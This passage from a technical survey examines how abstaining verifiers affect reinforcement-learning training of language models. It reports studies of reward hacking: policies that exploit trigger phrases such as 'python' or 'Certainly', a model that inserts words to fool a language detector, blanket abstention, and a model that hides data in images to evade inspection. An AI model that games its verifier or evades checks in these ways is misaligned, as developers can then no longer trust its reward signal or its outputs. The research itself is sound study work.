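The learner must also know the distribution of familiar inputs. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) proves that without this knowledge, the total of errors and penalized abstentions can grow at least as fast as √T, even for a class with a VC dimension of 1. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) gives an algorithm that keeps both totals growing more slowly than T for every class with a finite VC dimension. This guarantee assumes that the adversary chooses all the inputs in advance, whereas a policy adapts to the verdicts it receives.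 For adversaries who adapt, the guarantee requires a further condition on the class, which linear rules satisfy.

*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) attributes this result to the scoring, which differs from that of "knows what it knows" learning, where learning intervals fails. Abstaining on inserted inputs isn't penalized, so the regularity of the familiar inputs helps the learner even though it can't tell which they are. In policy training, abstaining on unfamiliar answers may be harmful, because the policy produces those answers when it tries something new.

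### Large moves in feature space

A small change to an input can move its embedding a long way. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, model this with an attacker who can move an embedding any distance, but only along a random direction. They prove that if a classifier must always answer, the attacker succeeds about half the time on at least one class. This is because the classifier has to assign every point to some class, and at least one class gets no more than half of the space. An attacker who moves an input from that class far enough will often land outside it.

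A classifier can defeat this attacker by copying the label of the nearest training example if the distance is below a threshold, and abstaining otherwise. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction almost never leads to the small region around an example of another class. The proof assumes that the classes are well separated and that the attacker can't choose the direction. The second assumption is a poor fit for a policy trained against a verifier, because the policy searches for whichever direction earns reward.

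Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, prove that if a classifier keeps its decision boundary and abstains on a larger region, its error rate on attacked inputs falls and its error rate on ordinary inputs rises, however the region was chosen. This follows almost directly from their definitions, which count an abstention as an error on ordinary inputs but not on attacked ones. The theorem doesn't quantify how steep the trade-off is, which depends on how well the region separates the two kinds of input.

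### Consensus among several models

Combining several models can limit errors without any assumptions about the true rule, provided that enough of the models are trustworthy. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a method for doing this with models that generate text or images, but the method works for any set of probability distributions, including those of verifiers choosing between "approve" and "reject".

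The developer has k models and assumes that s of them are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm picks a model at random and samples an output from it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to

average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give the output / average over all k models.

If it doesn't accept the output, it tries again, and after R failed rounds it abstains.

Suppose three verifiers approve a flawed proof with probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and s is 2. A randomly chosen verifier approves it 40% of the time. With R = 1, consensus sampling approves it 15% of the time, rejects it 45% of the time and abstains otherwise. With R = 3, it abstains only 6% of the time but approves the proof 23% of the time. Kalai and colleagues prove that the probability of a bad output is at most R times the average probability of a bad output among the s safest models. Here,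 that limits the probability of approving the flawed proof to 15% for R = 1 and 45% for R = 3.

Consensus sampling does not need to detect bad outputs. In one experiment, two of three image sources were ordinary, and the third hid a credit card number in each picture so that no inspection of the picture could reveal it. Over 30 prompts, the algorithm never returned a picture with a hidden number, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with R = 1 to zero with R = 4.

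The guarantee is only as good as the safest s models. If all three verifiers approve a flawed proof with a probability of 0.9, so does the algorithm, whatever the value of R, and it never abstains because the verifiers assign identical probabilities. The shared errors that Kohli measured across developers are therefore a problem for this method too. For long texts, even safe models may give each other's outputs very low probabilities, in which case the algorithm almost always abstains. Overlap is much easier to achieve for verdicts, because they have only two possible values.

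*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) adds that unsafe models can bias the result by giving safe outputs very low probabilities. It proposes a variant that returns one of the failed candidates instead of abstaining. A panel of verifiers using this variant would again have to judge every argument.

### A helpful and a hostile prover

In the results so far, the verifier judges whatever it receives. Another approach is to train it together with an opponent that tries to mislead it. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) adapts a protocol from complexity theory so that a verifier, Arthur, classifies an image from a small piece of it. Either Merlin, who wants Arthur to find the right class, or Morgana, who wants him to choose the wrong one, sends the piece. Arthur doesn't know who sent it and may answer "Don't know".

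On test data, completeness measures how often Arthur gives the right class when Merlin chooses the piece, and soundness measures how often Arthur avoids giving the wrong class when Morgana chooses it. "Don't know" therefore counts as a success for soundness but a failure for completeness.

Morgana prevents Merlin and Arthur from agreeing on a meaningless code. Suppose pictures of boats and of islands both contain sea and sky. Merlin could send a piece of sea for every boat and a piece of sky for every island. Arthur would then classify every picture correctly from pieces that carry no information about its class. A policy and a verifier could similarly settle on a stock phrase that earns approval. Morgana can exploit Merlin's code by sending sky from a picture of a boat, which makes Arthur answer "island". Arthur therefore learns to say "Don't know" to both sea and sky, so Merlin has to send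 something that appears in only one class, such as part of a hull.

Wäldchen and colleagues prove a guarantee for any fixed strategy of Merlin's. Suppose the best possible Arthur, facing the best possible Morgana, fails on a share ε of the images. Then we can set aside at most a share ε of the images so that, among the rest, every piece Merlin sends determines the class.

Setting images aside can hide a serious problem. In the researchers' example, the first class has six pictures with one fish each and one picture with six fruits. The second class has six pictures with one fruit each and one with the same six fish. Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and Arthur accepts this code. It fails on only the two crowded pictures out of 14. But each fish appears once in each class, so you can't tell the class of a random picture from the fact that it contains a particular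 fish. The researchers measure this imbalance and include it in a second bound, which also covers players who don't play perfectly. That bound depends on how good Morgana is at finding misleading pieces compared with Merlin, because a weak Morgana would make Arthur look sounder than he is.

A verifier of arguments could train in a similar way, with one model writing valid arguments and another writing persuasive invalid ones. The theorem doesn't carry over directly, because Merlin and Morgana can only select pieces that are in the image. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) extends the game to concepts extracted from the image, but the provers still choose from what the input contains. A policy writes its own text and can include false statements, so the verifier would also have to check whether each statement is true.

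## What a withheld verdict does to a training update

When the verifier withholds a verdict on an answer, the developer can assign that answer a fixed reward or leave it out of the update. Depending on this choice, the policy may learn to avoid answers that the verifier can't judge, or to produce more of them.

### The group-relative update

Many developers use GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt, for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 to train a mathematics model called DeepSeekMath. If the G answers in a group get the rewards r₁, …, r_G, each answer's advantage is

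Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The algorithm then moves the policy's parameters in the direction

(1/G) Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(answer i),

where π(answer i) is the policy's probability of writing that answer and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. A clipping rule limits how far one update can change the probabilities, and most versions add a KL penalty.

PPO trains a second network to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, so each answer's advantage depends on the verdicts on the other answers. Withholding one verdict can therefore change the update for the whole group.

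### Eight answers, three treatments

Suppose the policy writes eight proofs. The verifier approves two, rejects three and withholds its verdict on the other three. An approved proof earns a reward of 1 and a rejected proof earns 0. The table shows the advantages under three ways of treating the proofs without a verdict.

| Treatment of withheld proofs | Approved | Rejected | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
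| Count as 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Leave out | +1.22 | −0.82 | no update |
| Count as 0.5 | +1.44 | −1.12 | +0.16 |

If proofs with withheld verdicts count as 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Training then penalizes a proof the verifier couldn't judge exactly as much as one it rejected.

Leaving out the withheld proofs means computing the mean and standard deviation from the other five. The withheld proofs then have no direct effect on the policy, but their probability can still change because probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that, as in this group, 25% of the policy's proofs are approved, 37.5% are rejected and 37.5% are withheld. If an update multiplies the weight of approved proofs by 1.2 and divides the weight of rejected ones by 1.2, the withheld share rises to 38.0%.

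A reward of 0.5 favors withheld proofs here, because the verifier approved only 40% of the proofs it judged. Training therefore slightly encourages proofs the verifier can't judge. With this reward, a withheld proof gets a positive advantage whenever rejections outnumber approvals, which is normal on hard prompts, and a negative one when approvals outnumber rejections, as on easy prompts. A neutral reward would equal the approval rate among the judged proofs, here 0.4. That gives withheld proofs an advantage of zero and has nearly the same effect as leaving them out.

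*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) suggests that a policy might learn to collect a safe middling reward even on problems it can solve. In its experiment, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters solved grade-school mathematics problems and could answer "I don't know" for a reward of 0, while a wrong answer received a penalty of λ. Answering has the higher expected reward if the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). Below a critical penalty, the model kept answering. At four times that penalty, it abstained on at least 99% of problems in both training runs, including every problem that it had solved in all eight attempts before training. It had learned to abstain in general instead of weighing each problem. The verifier didn't abstain in this experiment, but a policy might similarly learn to write unjudgeable proofs in general if these earned more than honest attempts.

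### Groups without a gradient

If all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the policy nothing. When each answer independently earns approval with probability p, and otherwise gets 0, the chance of such a group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

If each answer earns a reward with probability p, the chance that all eight earn none is under 1% for p = 0.5 but 66% for p = 0.05. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that, on a hard set of mathematics problems, two models earned no reward on 83% and 79% of prompts before training, and still on about 78% after one pass through the data. The KL penalty still applies on these prompts and pulls the policy back towards the reference model, so the policy can lose skills there.

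How withheld verdicts are scored affects how often a group has no gradient. If the verifier approves 25% of proofs, rejects 37.5% and abstains on 37.5%, a group of eight has a 10.0% chance of having no gradient when withheld verdicts count as 0. Leaving them out raises the chance to 12.3%, because the group then needs at least one approval and one rejection to have a gradient. Counting them as 0.5 lowers it to 0.1%, but the extra gradients are harmful. In a group with five rejected and three withheld proofs, the withheld proofs get an advantage of +1.29 and the rejected ones get −0.77. Since the group has no approved proofs, the policy mainly learns to write proofs that the verifier can't judge.

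Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *JURY-RL* while training without an answer key. Their system takes the most common answer in a group and tries to prove it correct in Lean. If the proof succeeds, every copy of that answer gets a reward of 1. A failed attempt is close to a withheld verdict, because the answer may be wrong or the software may have failed to translate the problem or find a proof. Giving the whole group 0 would stop learning on that prompt, and rewarding the most common answer could reinforce a common mistake.

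The fallback penalises the most common answer and rewards the others, giving more to those that agree with each other. Suppose five answers are 12, two are 15 and one is 9, and Lean can't confirm 12. With the method's penalty constant set to 1, the rewards are −0.23 for each 12, +0.49 for each 15 and +0.18 for the 9, which add up to zero across the eight answers, apart from rounding. The prompt now has a gradient, but if 12 was right and only the translation failed, the update makes the correct answer less likely and two wrong ones more likely. This harm seems to have been limited in practice, as the method reached about the same single-answer accuracy across three models as training on the true answers.

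*VeriGate* uses a second scorer instead. When the verifier gives every answer in a group 0, the advantages come from a process reward model, which grades individual reasoning steps. In all other groups with a gradient, they come from the original verifier alone. The method raised average accuracy by about 20% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 12% for one with 7 billion. A developer could use a similar fallback when a verifier abstains on a whole group. But Agrawal and colleagues found that the second scorer's grades matched correctness much less well on harder problems, where the fallback is most likely to be needed.

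### How abstention changes the learning signal

Under random errors, a single number summarises how much a verifier teaches. Let t be its approval rate on correct answers and f its approval rate on wrong ones. Then

J = t − f.

This is the quantity 1 − a − b from the earlier discussion of random errors, and statisticians call it Youden's index. To see its role in GRPO, suppose a share s of the policy's answers are correct. The average reward is m = st + (1 − s)f, so

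correct answers beat the average by t − m = (1 − s)J,

wrong answers fall short of it by m − f = sJ.

The gap between them is J. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the gap after GRPO divides by the standard deviation:

gap in advantage = J / √(m(1 − m)).

If J is positive, training makes correct answers more likely relative to wrong ones. If it is zero, the policy drifts, and if it is negative, training makes the policy worse. Rad and colleagues tested this on Python tasks by flipping verdicts at random, and the direction of training changed at J = 0, as predicted.

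Suppose a verifier approves 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so J = 0.6. The developer then lets it abstain, and it withdraws 40% of its approvals of correct answers and 80% of its approvals of wrong ones. If withheld answers count as 0, the approval rates become

t = 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and f = 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06,

so J falls to 0.48. With half of the policy's answers correct, the share of approvals that are right was 0.9/1.2 = 75% and is now 0.54/0.60 = 90%. Learning slows down while the reward becomes cleaner. Dividing by the standard deviation makes up for part of the loss, because approvals are now rarer. The gap in advantage falls from 1.22 to 1.05, or by 14%, while J falls by 20%.

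The verifier is twice as likely to withdraw a wrong approval as a right one, but J still falls because correct answers had three times as many approvals to begin with. J would rise only if the verifier were more than three times as likely to withdraw a wrong approval as a right one.

J also doesn't capture everything that matters in training. In the experiments by Rad and colleagues, as Gupta and Joshi report them, a verifier with J = 0.3 led to a final score of 16.0 when most of its errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false approvals, compared with 20.8 for an error-free verifier. So at equal J, fewer false approvals are better. We can't tell from these results whether that advantage would offset a drop in J from 0.6 to 0.48.

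### A trick the policy can repeat

The reason to abstain is that a policy can exploit some false approvals. If all errors were random, abstaining in this way would not be worthwhile, since training with the original verifier already moved the policy in the right direction. Suppose the policy occasionally uses a trick that the original verifier always approves. The abstaining verifier withholds its verdict on 80% of these answers and approves the other 20%. The next table adds this trick to the example, assuming it is still too rare to affect the group average. All figures are differences in reward, before dividing by the standard deviation.

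| Treatment | Lead of correct over wrong answers | Trick's lead over the average |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier never abstains | 0.60 | +0.40 |
| Withheld counts as 0 | 0.48 | −0.10 |
| Withheld left out | 0.53 | +0.11 |
| Withheld counts as 0.5 | 0.54 | +0.15 |

The trick becomes a losing strategy only if withheld answers count as 0. Leaving them out of the update weakens the incentive to use the trick but can't reverse it, because the trick gains whenever the verifier approves it and loses nothing when the verifier abstains. Its expected advantage stays positive even if the verifier abstains 99% of the time. An uncertainty penalty can push such an answer's score below its competitors', but only if the answer stays in the update.

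Counting withheld answers as 0 suppresses the trick only while the trick earns approval less often than the policy's other answers, which earn it 30% of the time in the example. On a hard prompt where the other answers earn approval 5% of the time, a trick that earns it 20% of the time is again the best strategy, and the verifier would have to abstain on more than 95% of the trick's uses to suppress it.

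This treatment penalizes good answers that look strange just as much. Suppose a sound new proof method gets the same verdicts as the trick, with 80% withheld and 20% approved. It also ends up 0.10 below the average, so training suppresses it. The rewards are identical in both cases, so the algorithm can't treat them differently.

Moya and colleagues prove a general version of this point for verifiers that never reject a correct answer. For any training record, if the correct answers and errors among the approved answers were swapped, the verifier would have given the same verdicts, and every prompt, answer, verdict and gradient in the record would be the same. An adjustment to training that reduces errors in the original case would therefore reduce correct answers in the swapped case. So no method that uses only the record can guarantee fewer errors without a loss of correct answers.

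Moya and colleagues used audits to find out whether some approved answers were actually correct, then corrected the training update with this extra information. In their language-model experiment, correctness had been falling while the verifier's score rose, and the correction reversed that fall. For an abstaining verifier, the withheld answers are the natural candidates for an audit, but auditing only those would miss any trick that the verifier confidently approves.

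### Learning only from rejections

Some verifiers are much more reliable when they reject than when they approve. A program that fails a test has a bug, but one that passes may still fail on an untested input. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) calls this one-sided verifiability and proposes training only on the rejections. Approved answers count as unlabelled, so the verifier in effect abstains whenever it doesn't reject.

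The table shows how one-sided three kinds of verifier are, measured on answers from two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The ranges cover both models and, for code, three benchmarks.

| Verifier | Rejected answers that are wrong | Approved answers that are wrong | Wrong answers that it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests for code | 100% | 20–67% | 82–91% |
| Constraint checks for logic puzzles | 100% | 73–78% | 35–56% |
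| Language model for olympiad problems | 96–97% | 44–46% | 9–13% |

The 100% figures hold by construction, since every correct answer satisfies the tests and constraints. The language model is a copy of the policy that reviews the policy's own solution. It rarely rejects a correct answer but misses about nine errors in ten. This is partly deliberate, since it is prompted to reject only if it finds a specific error that changes the answer, and to approve when in doubt.

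Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO) pushes down each rejected answer with a loss borrowed from research on making models forget unwanted material. Let Δ be the logarithm of the policy's probability for the answer minus the logarithm of the reference model's. The loss is

L = (2/β) log(1 + e^(βΔ)),

and its slope, which sets how hard training pushes, is 2σ(βΔ), where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry model. In the experiments, β is 0.1. If the policy and the reference model give the answer the same probability, Δ is 0 and the slope is 1. Suppose training has lowered the probability of each token in a 1,000-token answer by about 2%. Then Δ is −20 and the slope is 0.24. The push fades once the policy has largely abandoned the answer, so training doesn't keep driving its probability down at full strength.

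Rejections tell the policy what to avoid but not what to do instead. If the verifier rejects the whole group, pushing every answer down could simply lead to new kinds of failure. NOPO therefore multiplies the loss by a group weight,

w = (number of approved answers / G)^γ, with γ = 1 by default.

A group of eight answers with two approvals and six rejections has a weight of 0.25, so its rejected answers have a total weight of 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 before averaging. With six approvals and two rejections, the total is also 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. A group with no approvals has a weight of 0. The method only counts the approvals, as a sign that the policy can solve the prompt, and never reinforces an approved answer directly.

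Xu and colleagues compared NOPO with GRPO on five benchmarks. Their main measure is pass@16, the share of problems for which at least one of 16 attempts passes the full tests or matches the true answer. NOPO averaged 52.9% with the smaller model and 52.1% with the larger one, compared with 48.9% and 48.3% for GRPO. On code and logic puzzles, NOPO led by 3.0 to 6.7 percentage points. The method has little to learn from when the verifier rarely rejects an attempt. On the olympiad problems, where the language model flagged few errors, NOPO led by 0.9 points with the smaller model and trailed by 0.5 with the larger one.

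The group weight accounts for much of the benefit. Without it, the larger model trained with the same loss averaged 49.4%, about one point above GRPO. The main comparison tested the policies on the problems they had trained on, though training used only the partial verifier. When policies trained on one code benchmark, CodeContests, were tested on three others, NOPO averaged 29.5% and GRPO averaged 23.3%, slightly below the untrained model's 23.7%.

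The picture changes with the number of attempts. These are the results for the smaller model on CodeContests:

| Training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

NOPO helped the policy solve more problems in at least one of several attempts, but it hardly improved success on a single attempt. On LiveCodeBench, another code benchmark, its single-attempt accuracy was 25.3%, slightly below the untrained model's 26.0%, while GRPO reached 29.4%. This matters in the setting NOPO is meant for, because a user with 16 attempts needs a way to find the correct one, and a developer who had a reliable verifier for that could have trained with it. When only one answer was allowed, GRPO did better in these tests despite its false approvals.

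Still, NOPO made the verifier's approvals more reliable. After training on CodeContests, 16.6% of the smaller model's approved answers were wrong, down from 20.7% before. Training with GRPO raised this share.

NOPO doesn't cover a verifier with three verdicts, but it could be extended to one. In the group of eight proofs, training would lower the probability of the three rejected ones and leave the other five alone. The developer would have to decide whether withheld proofs count towards the group weight, which is 5/8 if they do and 2/8 if they don't. If they count, training would still push strongly away from the rejected proofs in a group with no approvals and many unjudgeable proofs, and some of the freed probability would go to the unjudgeable ones.

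### Rewards that exist but go unseen

The treatments so far are rules for filling a gap in the data. A more principled approach starts from the fact that a proof is either valid or invalid, even when the verifier withholds its verdict. A monitored Markov decision process, or Mon-MDP, formally models this situation. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a reward and a new state. A Mon-MDP adds a monitor, which shows the agent either the true reward or the symbol ⊥, meaning "not observed". The agent's goal is to maximise the true rewards, including those it never sees. The monitor has its own state, which the agent's actions may influence.

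Optimistic exploration, a standard method, can fail when rewards are hidden. An optimistic algorithm assumes that an untried action gives a high reward, tries it, and lowers the estimate if it doesn't. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives the example of a corridor with a small coin near the start and a large coin at the far end. The agent sees a coin's value only if it has first pressed a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are equally valuable, so it skips the button and takes the nearer coin. It never sees the reward, so it never corrects the estimate and keeps taking the small coin. An optimistic policy could get stuck in the same way on a type of proof that the verifier never judges.

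*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two cases. If the agent can observe every reward at least sometimes, it can learn the best policy. If some reward is never observable, the agent can't tell which of many possible problems it faces. The paper defines the best policy in this case as the one that does best in the worst of these problems, where every never-observable reward has its lowest possible value. For instance, suppose one path leads to a snake, one to gold, and one to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. If the agent can never observe the outcome of the third path, it should take the gold.

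Pessimism applied too early would prevent learning, because the agent would avoid any action whose reward it hasn't seen, even if a few more tries would reveal it. The algorithm by Kazemipour and colleagues therefore alternates between episodes in which it seeks out rewards it has never observed and episodes in which it pursues the highest reward, assuming the worst about those still unseen. They prove an upper bound on the number of steps in which it falls noticeably short of the best policy. This bound grows in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of observing a reward. If a verifier judges some type of proof only 5% of the time, the bound is 20 times as high as it would be if the verifier always gave a judgment. A lower bound for a simpler problem shows that this dependence is essentially unavoidable.

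In one test, the agent had to cross a grid in which some cells had a hidden reward of −10. The new algorithm learned to avoid those cells, even when the monitor showed the other rewards only 5% of the time. An older algorithm kept entering them because it started with random reward estimates and never observed a reward there to correct them.

The pessimistic solution gives the lowest possible reward to any type of proof that the verifier never judges. If the verifier awards 0 or 1, that reward is 0, the same as for a rejection. If scores run from −1 to 1, it is −1, and 0 would be a middling reward. Under the model, if the verifier occasionally judges a type of proof, a withheld proof of that type should instead get the type's average reward, which the developer can estimate from the verdicts so far. Sending a small random sample of withheld proofs to a human grader would make an unsolvable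 problem solvable, provided that the sample eventually covers every type.

Two of the model's assumptions fit verifiers poorly. First, the monitor must be truthful, showing either the true reward or nothing, so a verifier would need a selective risk of zero. Second, the guarantees cover only problems with a limited set of states and actions that the agent can visit repeatedly. Proofs almost never recur exactly, so the developer has to decide which ones count as the same type.

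### Comparing the treatments

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, replaced the list of states with neural networks and compared three ways of treating unseen rewards. Their agent, a simulated robot that waters plants on a grid, receives a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant and −1 for watering a wet one. At each step it can ask for monitoring, which reveals the reward but carries a penalty of 0.2. The best policy is to learn the rewards for watering and then stop asking.

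The agent that counted unseen rewards as 0 never stopped asking for monitoring. The agent that ignored steps with unseen rewards asked for monitoring whenever it watered a plant, because it had learned about watering only from monitored steps. Only the agent that filled in unseen rewards with a learned reward model found the best policy. The first two agents had learned to prefer being monitored, which made their policies worse here. With an abstaining verifier, a similar preference for answers the verifier can judge might be either useful caution or a loss of good ideas.

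The learned reward model could also be badly wrong. In another experiment, the agent saw rewards only in one half of the room, and the other half contained cacti, which should not be watered. It had never seen a cactus with a visible reward, and it watered them about as often as ordinary plants. Filling in a reward when the verifier withholds a verdict carries the same risk, because the proof is unlike those the verifier could judge.

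A cautious version used 500 reward models and optimised for the worst few in a random sample of them. In a test with several kinds of unfamiliar plant, the ordinary agent watered one kind about four times per episode, and the cautious agents watered it about a fifth as often. The cautious agents watered familiar plants slightly more often than the ordinary agent. The approach resembles lowering the reward when an ensemble disagrees, but it applies only where there is no verdict.

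No study appears to have compared the three treatments for an abstaining verifier that trains a language model. Gupta and Joshi sort the remedies in their survey into ten families, and a verifier that abstains is not among them. Some related choices give partial evidence:

- **Truncated answers.** An answer that hits the length limit has no final result to check. According to Gupta and Joshi, one study found that penalising these answers adds noise to the reward. Another found that leaving them out helps when the limit is short but not when it is long.
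- **Unreliable verdicts.** In one study they review, a verifier checked candidate answers with software tools, and only 25% to 39% of its approvals were right. Using its verdicts as weights in a vote improved training, while discarding the answers that failed its check made training worse.
- **Unreadable output.** *VeriLogic* (2026) trains a model to reason about whether a statement follows, its negation follows, or neither can be settled. If the program can't read one of these lines of reasoning, it excludes that part from the update. If it can't read the final answer, the answer earns 0.

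The choices in *VeriLogic* are reasonable for formatting problems, which the policy can easily fix, but harder to justify for a proof that only this verifier can't read. A direct test would plant a trick and a sound but unfamiliar method, train the same policy against the same abstaining verifier under each treatment of withheld verdicts, and record how often the policy uses the trick and how often it uses the method.

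## What happens over a long training run

Each update changes the policy only slightly, but a training run may include hundreds or thousands of updates. Over that time, the policy can learn to trigger a verifier error that depends on a feature of its answers, even if that feature is uncommon at first.

### Random and systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic verifier errors on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers exactly, so the researchers could add chosen errors and still measure true accuracy. The random errors flipped a fixed share of the verdicts, while the systematic errors depended on the answer. The researchers trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and an OLMo3 model with 7 billion for 500 steps, with 256 answers per step. The table shows how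 often the trained models solved a new problem in a single attempt.

| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3 | OLMo3 |
|---|---|---|
| (Untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Approves a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common formula layout | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Approves wrong results within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
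| Approves any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Approves any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning. Rejecting answers in one layout had the same effect, because the policy stopped using that layout and then learned normally. A delay can still lower the final score if the run has a fixed length. When the verifier rejected half of OLMo3's right answers at random, the model finished 13.5 points behind.

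Approving near misses led to a plateau. By about step 50, the verifier was approving almost every wrong answer, which left few groups with a gradient.

Rewarding "python" led to collapse because the policy began to write code-like text and then make up the code's output. Rewarding "certainly" let the policy keep much of its accuracy, because the word only opened solutions that were otherwise mostly sound. Repeat runs with three random seeds gave the same pattern, as did a model with 32 billion parameters.

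### Which errors a policy learns to trigger

To predict whether a trigger leads to a plateau or a collapse, Egashira and colleagues defined its conditional advantage:

C(t) = average true advantage of the answers that contain trigger t,

where the true advantage is the one an error-free verifier would give. It is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than the policy's other answers. The researchers then trained 51 more policies, each against a verifier that approved any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Every phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. Four of the runs show the pattern:

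| Phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases associated with good answers became more common as those answers did, and training plateaued. A phrase associated with bad answers caused a collapse if it was common at the start. One such phrase, "Reason step by", comes from the prompt, and the policy ended up repeating the prompt instead of solving the problem. If such a phrase was rare at the start, it tended to disappear before the policy could learn to rely on it. Similarly, one instruction-tuned model never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw involving that word did no harm.

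The verifier's initial error rate is therefore a poor guide to the outcome. In one test, the researchers halved the range of near misses the verifier accepted, leaving only those on one side of the right answer. The new verifier made strictly fewer errors, but training against it went worse, especially for OLMo3. The researchers suggest that it pushed the policy towards consistent overestimates or underestimates.

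### Two studies in which errors did little harm

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reached a more reassuring conclusion with random errors. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each. With probability p, they inverted every test result for a whole group of answers. An answer's reward r becomes 1 − r, the group's mean m becomes 1 − m, and the standard deviation stays the same, so every advantage A simply changes sign. The expected advantage is

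(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

With p = 0.2, the average push is in the same direction as before and 60% as strong, ignoring clipping and a penalty for bad formatting. Gupta and Joshi cite the study as showing tolerance of up to 15% noise, and its results suggest a slightly higher limit. Late in training, the true reward was within one percentage point of the error-free run with up to 20% noise, and about two points lower with 30%. However, the confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of up to 2.9 points. Noise also seemed to do more damage when it affected single answers or tests instead of whole groups, though most of those settings had only one or two runs.

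Plesner and colleagues drew these errors afresh each time, so the policy had nothing stable to exploit. They also used language models as verifiers, whose errors can be systematic. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true reward peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 with real tests. With a four-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 after 39 steps and then declined while the judge's score rose. They trained only once with each judge, but the second run looks much more like reward hacking than random noise.

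Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied naturally occurring, repeatable verifier errors. MBPP's three tests per problem accept some wrong programs, and accept the same ones every time. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 400 steps with these tests as the verifier, and trained a second copy with about 100 extra tests per problem instead. The model trained with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward in training. On new problems, it was only 0.20 points worse, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points. About 15% of the programs that earned reward from the original tests failed the extra ones. This share hardly changed during training, and only about half of those programs were wrong, because the extra tests had faults too.

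These persistent errors didn't cause a plateau or a collapse, apparently because training selected existing errors without teaching new ones. Zhang found that the untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs. When a group contained both a right program and a wrong one that passed, both earned the same reward, so nothing pushed the policy from one to the other. It may also matter that each leak belongs to a single problem, though the study didn't test this. A program that slips past the tests for one problem earns nothing on the next, whereas a policy can use "python" everywhere.

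The three studies are consistent if the outcome depends on whether the policy can learn a habit that earns false approvals on many prompts. With random errors there is no such habit to learn, and with leaky tests there are only scattered ones. Zhang's result may not hold for stronger policies or much longer runs. Two other small models showed no growth in false approvals over 800 steps, but one of those experiments would probably not have detected a rise of four points.

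### A verifier that withholds whole classes of argument

None of these experiments used an abstaining verifier. But some of the results carry over if an abstention counts as 0, because abstaining on a correct answer then affects the policy the same way a false rejection does.

Suppose a verifier abstains on every proof by counterexample. The policy might stop writing such proofs or learn to disguise them. This is an inference from the closest experiment, in which Egashira and colleagues' verifier rejected every answer in English, including the right ones. Almost no answer earned a reward at first. Qwen3 then learned to answer in Chinese, after which its arithmetic improved. OLMo3 instead inserted repetitive words that misled the language-detection software. The loss from abandoning counterexamples would be small if the policy could recast them as standard proofs, and larger if some problems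 could be solved only by counterexample.

A policy can't escape in this way if the verifier abstains on a whole subject, such as topology, because every answer on that subject earns 0 and learning there stalls. Egashira and colleagues make the same argument about false rejections but didn't test it. The stall may affect the problems the policy has most to learn from. Gupta and Joshi report that verifiers in one study rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter. If abstentions followed the same pattern, hard problems would give the policy much less feedback than easy ones.

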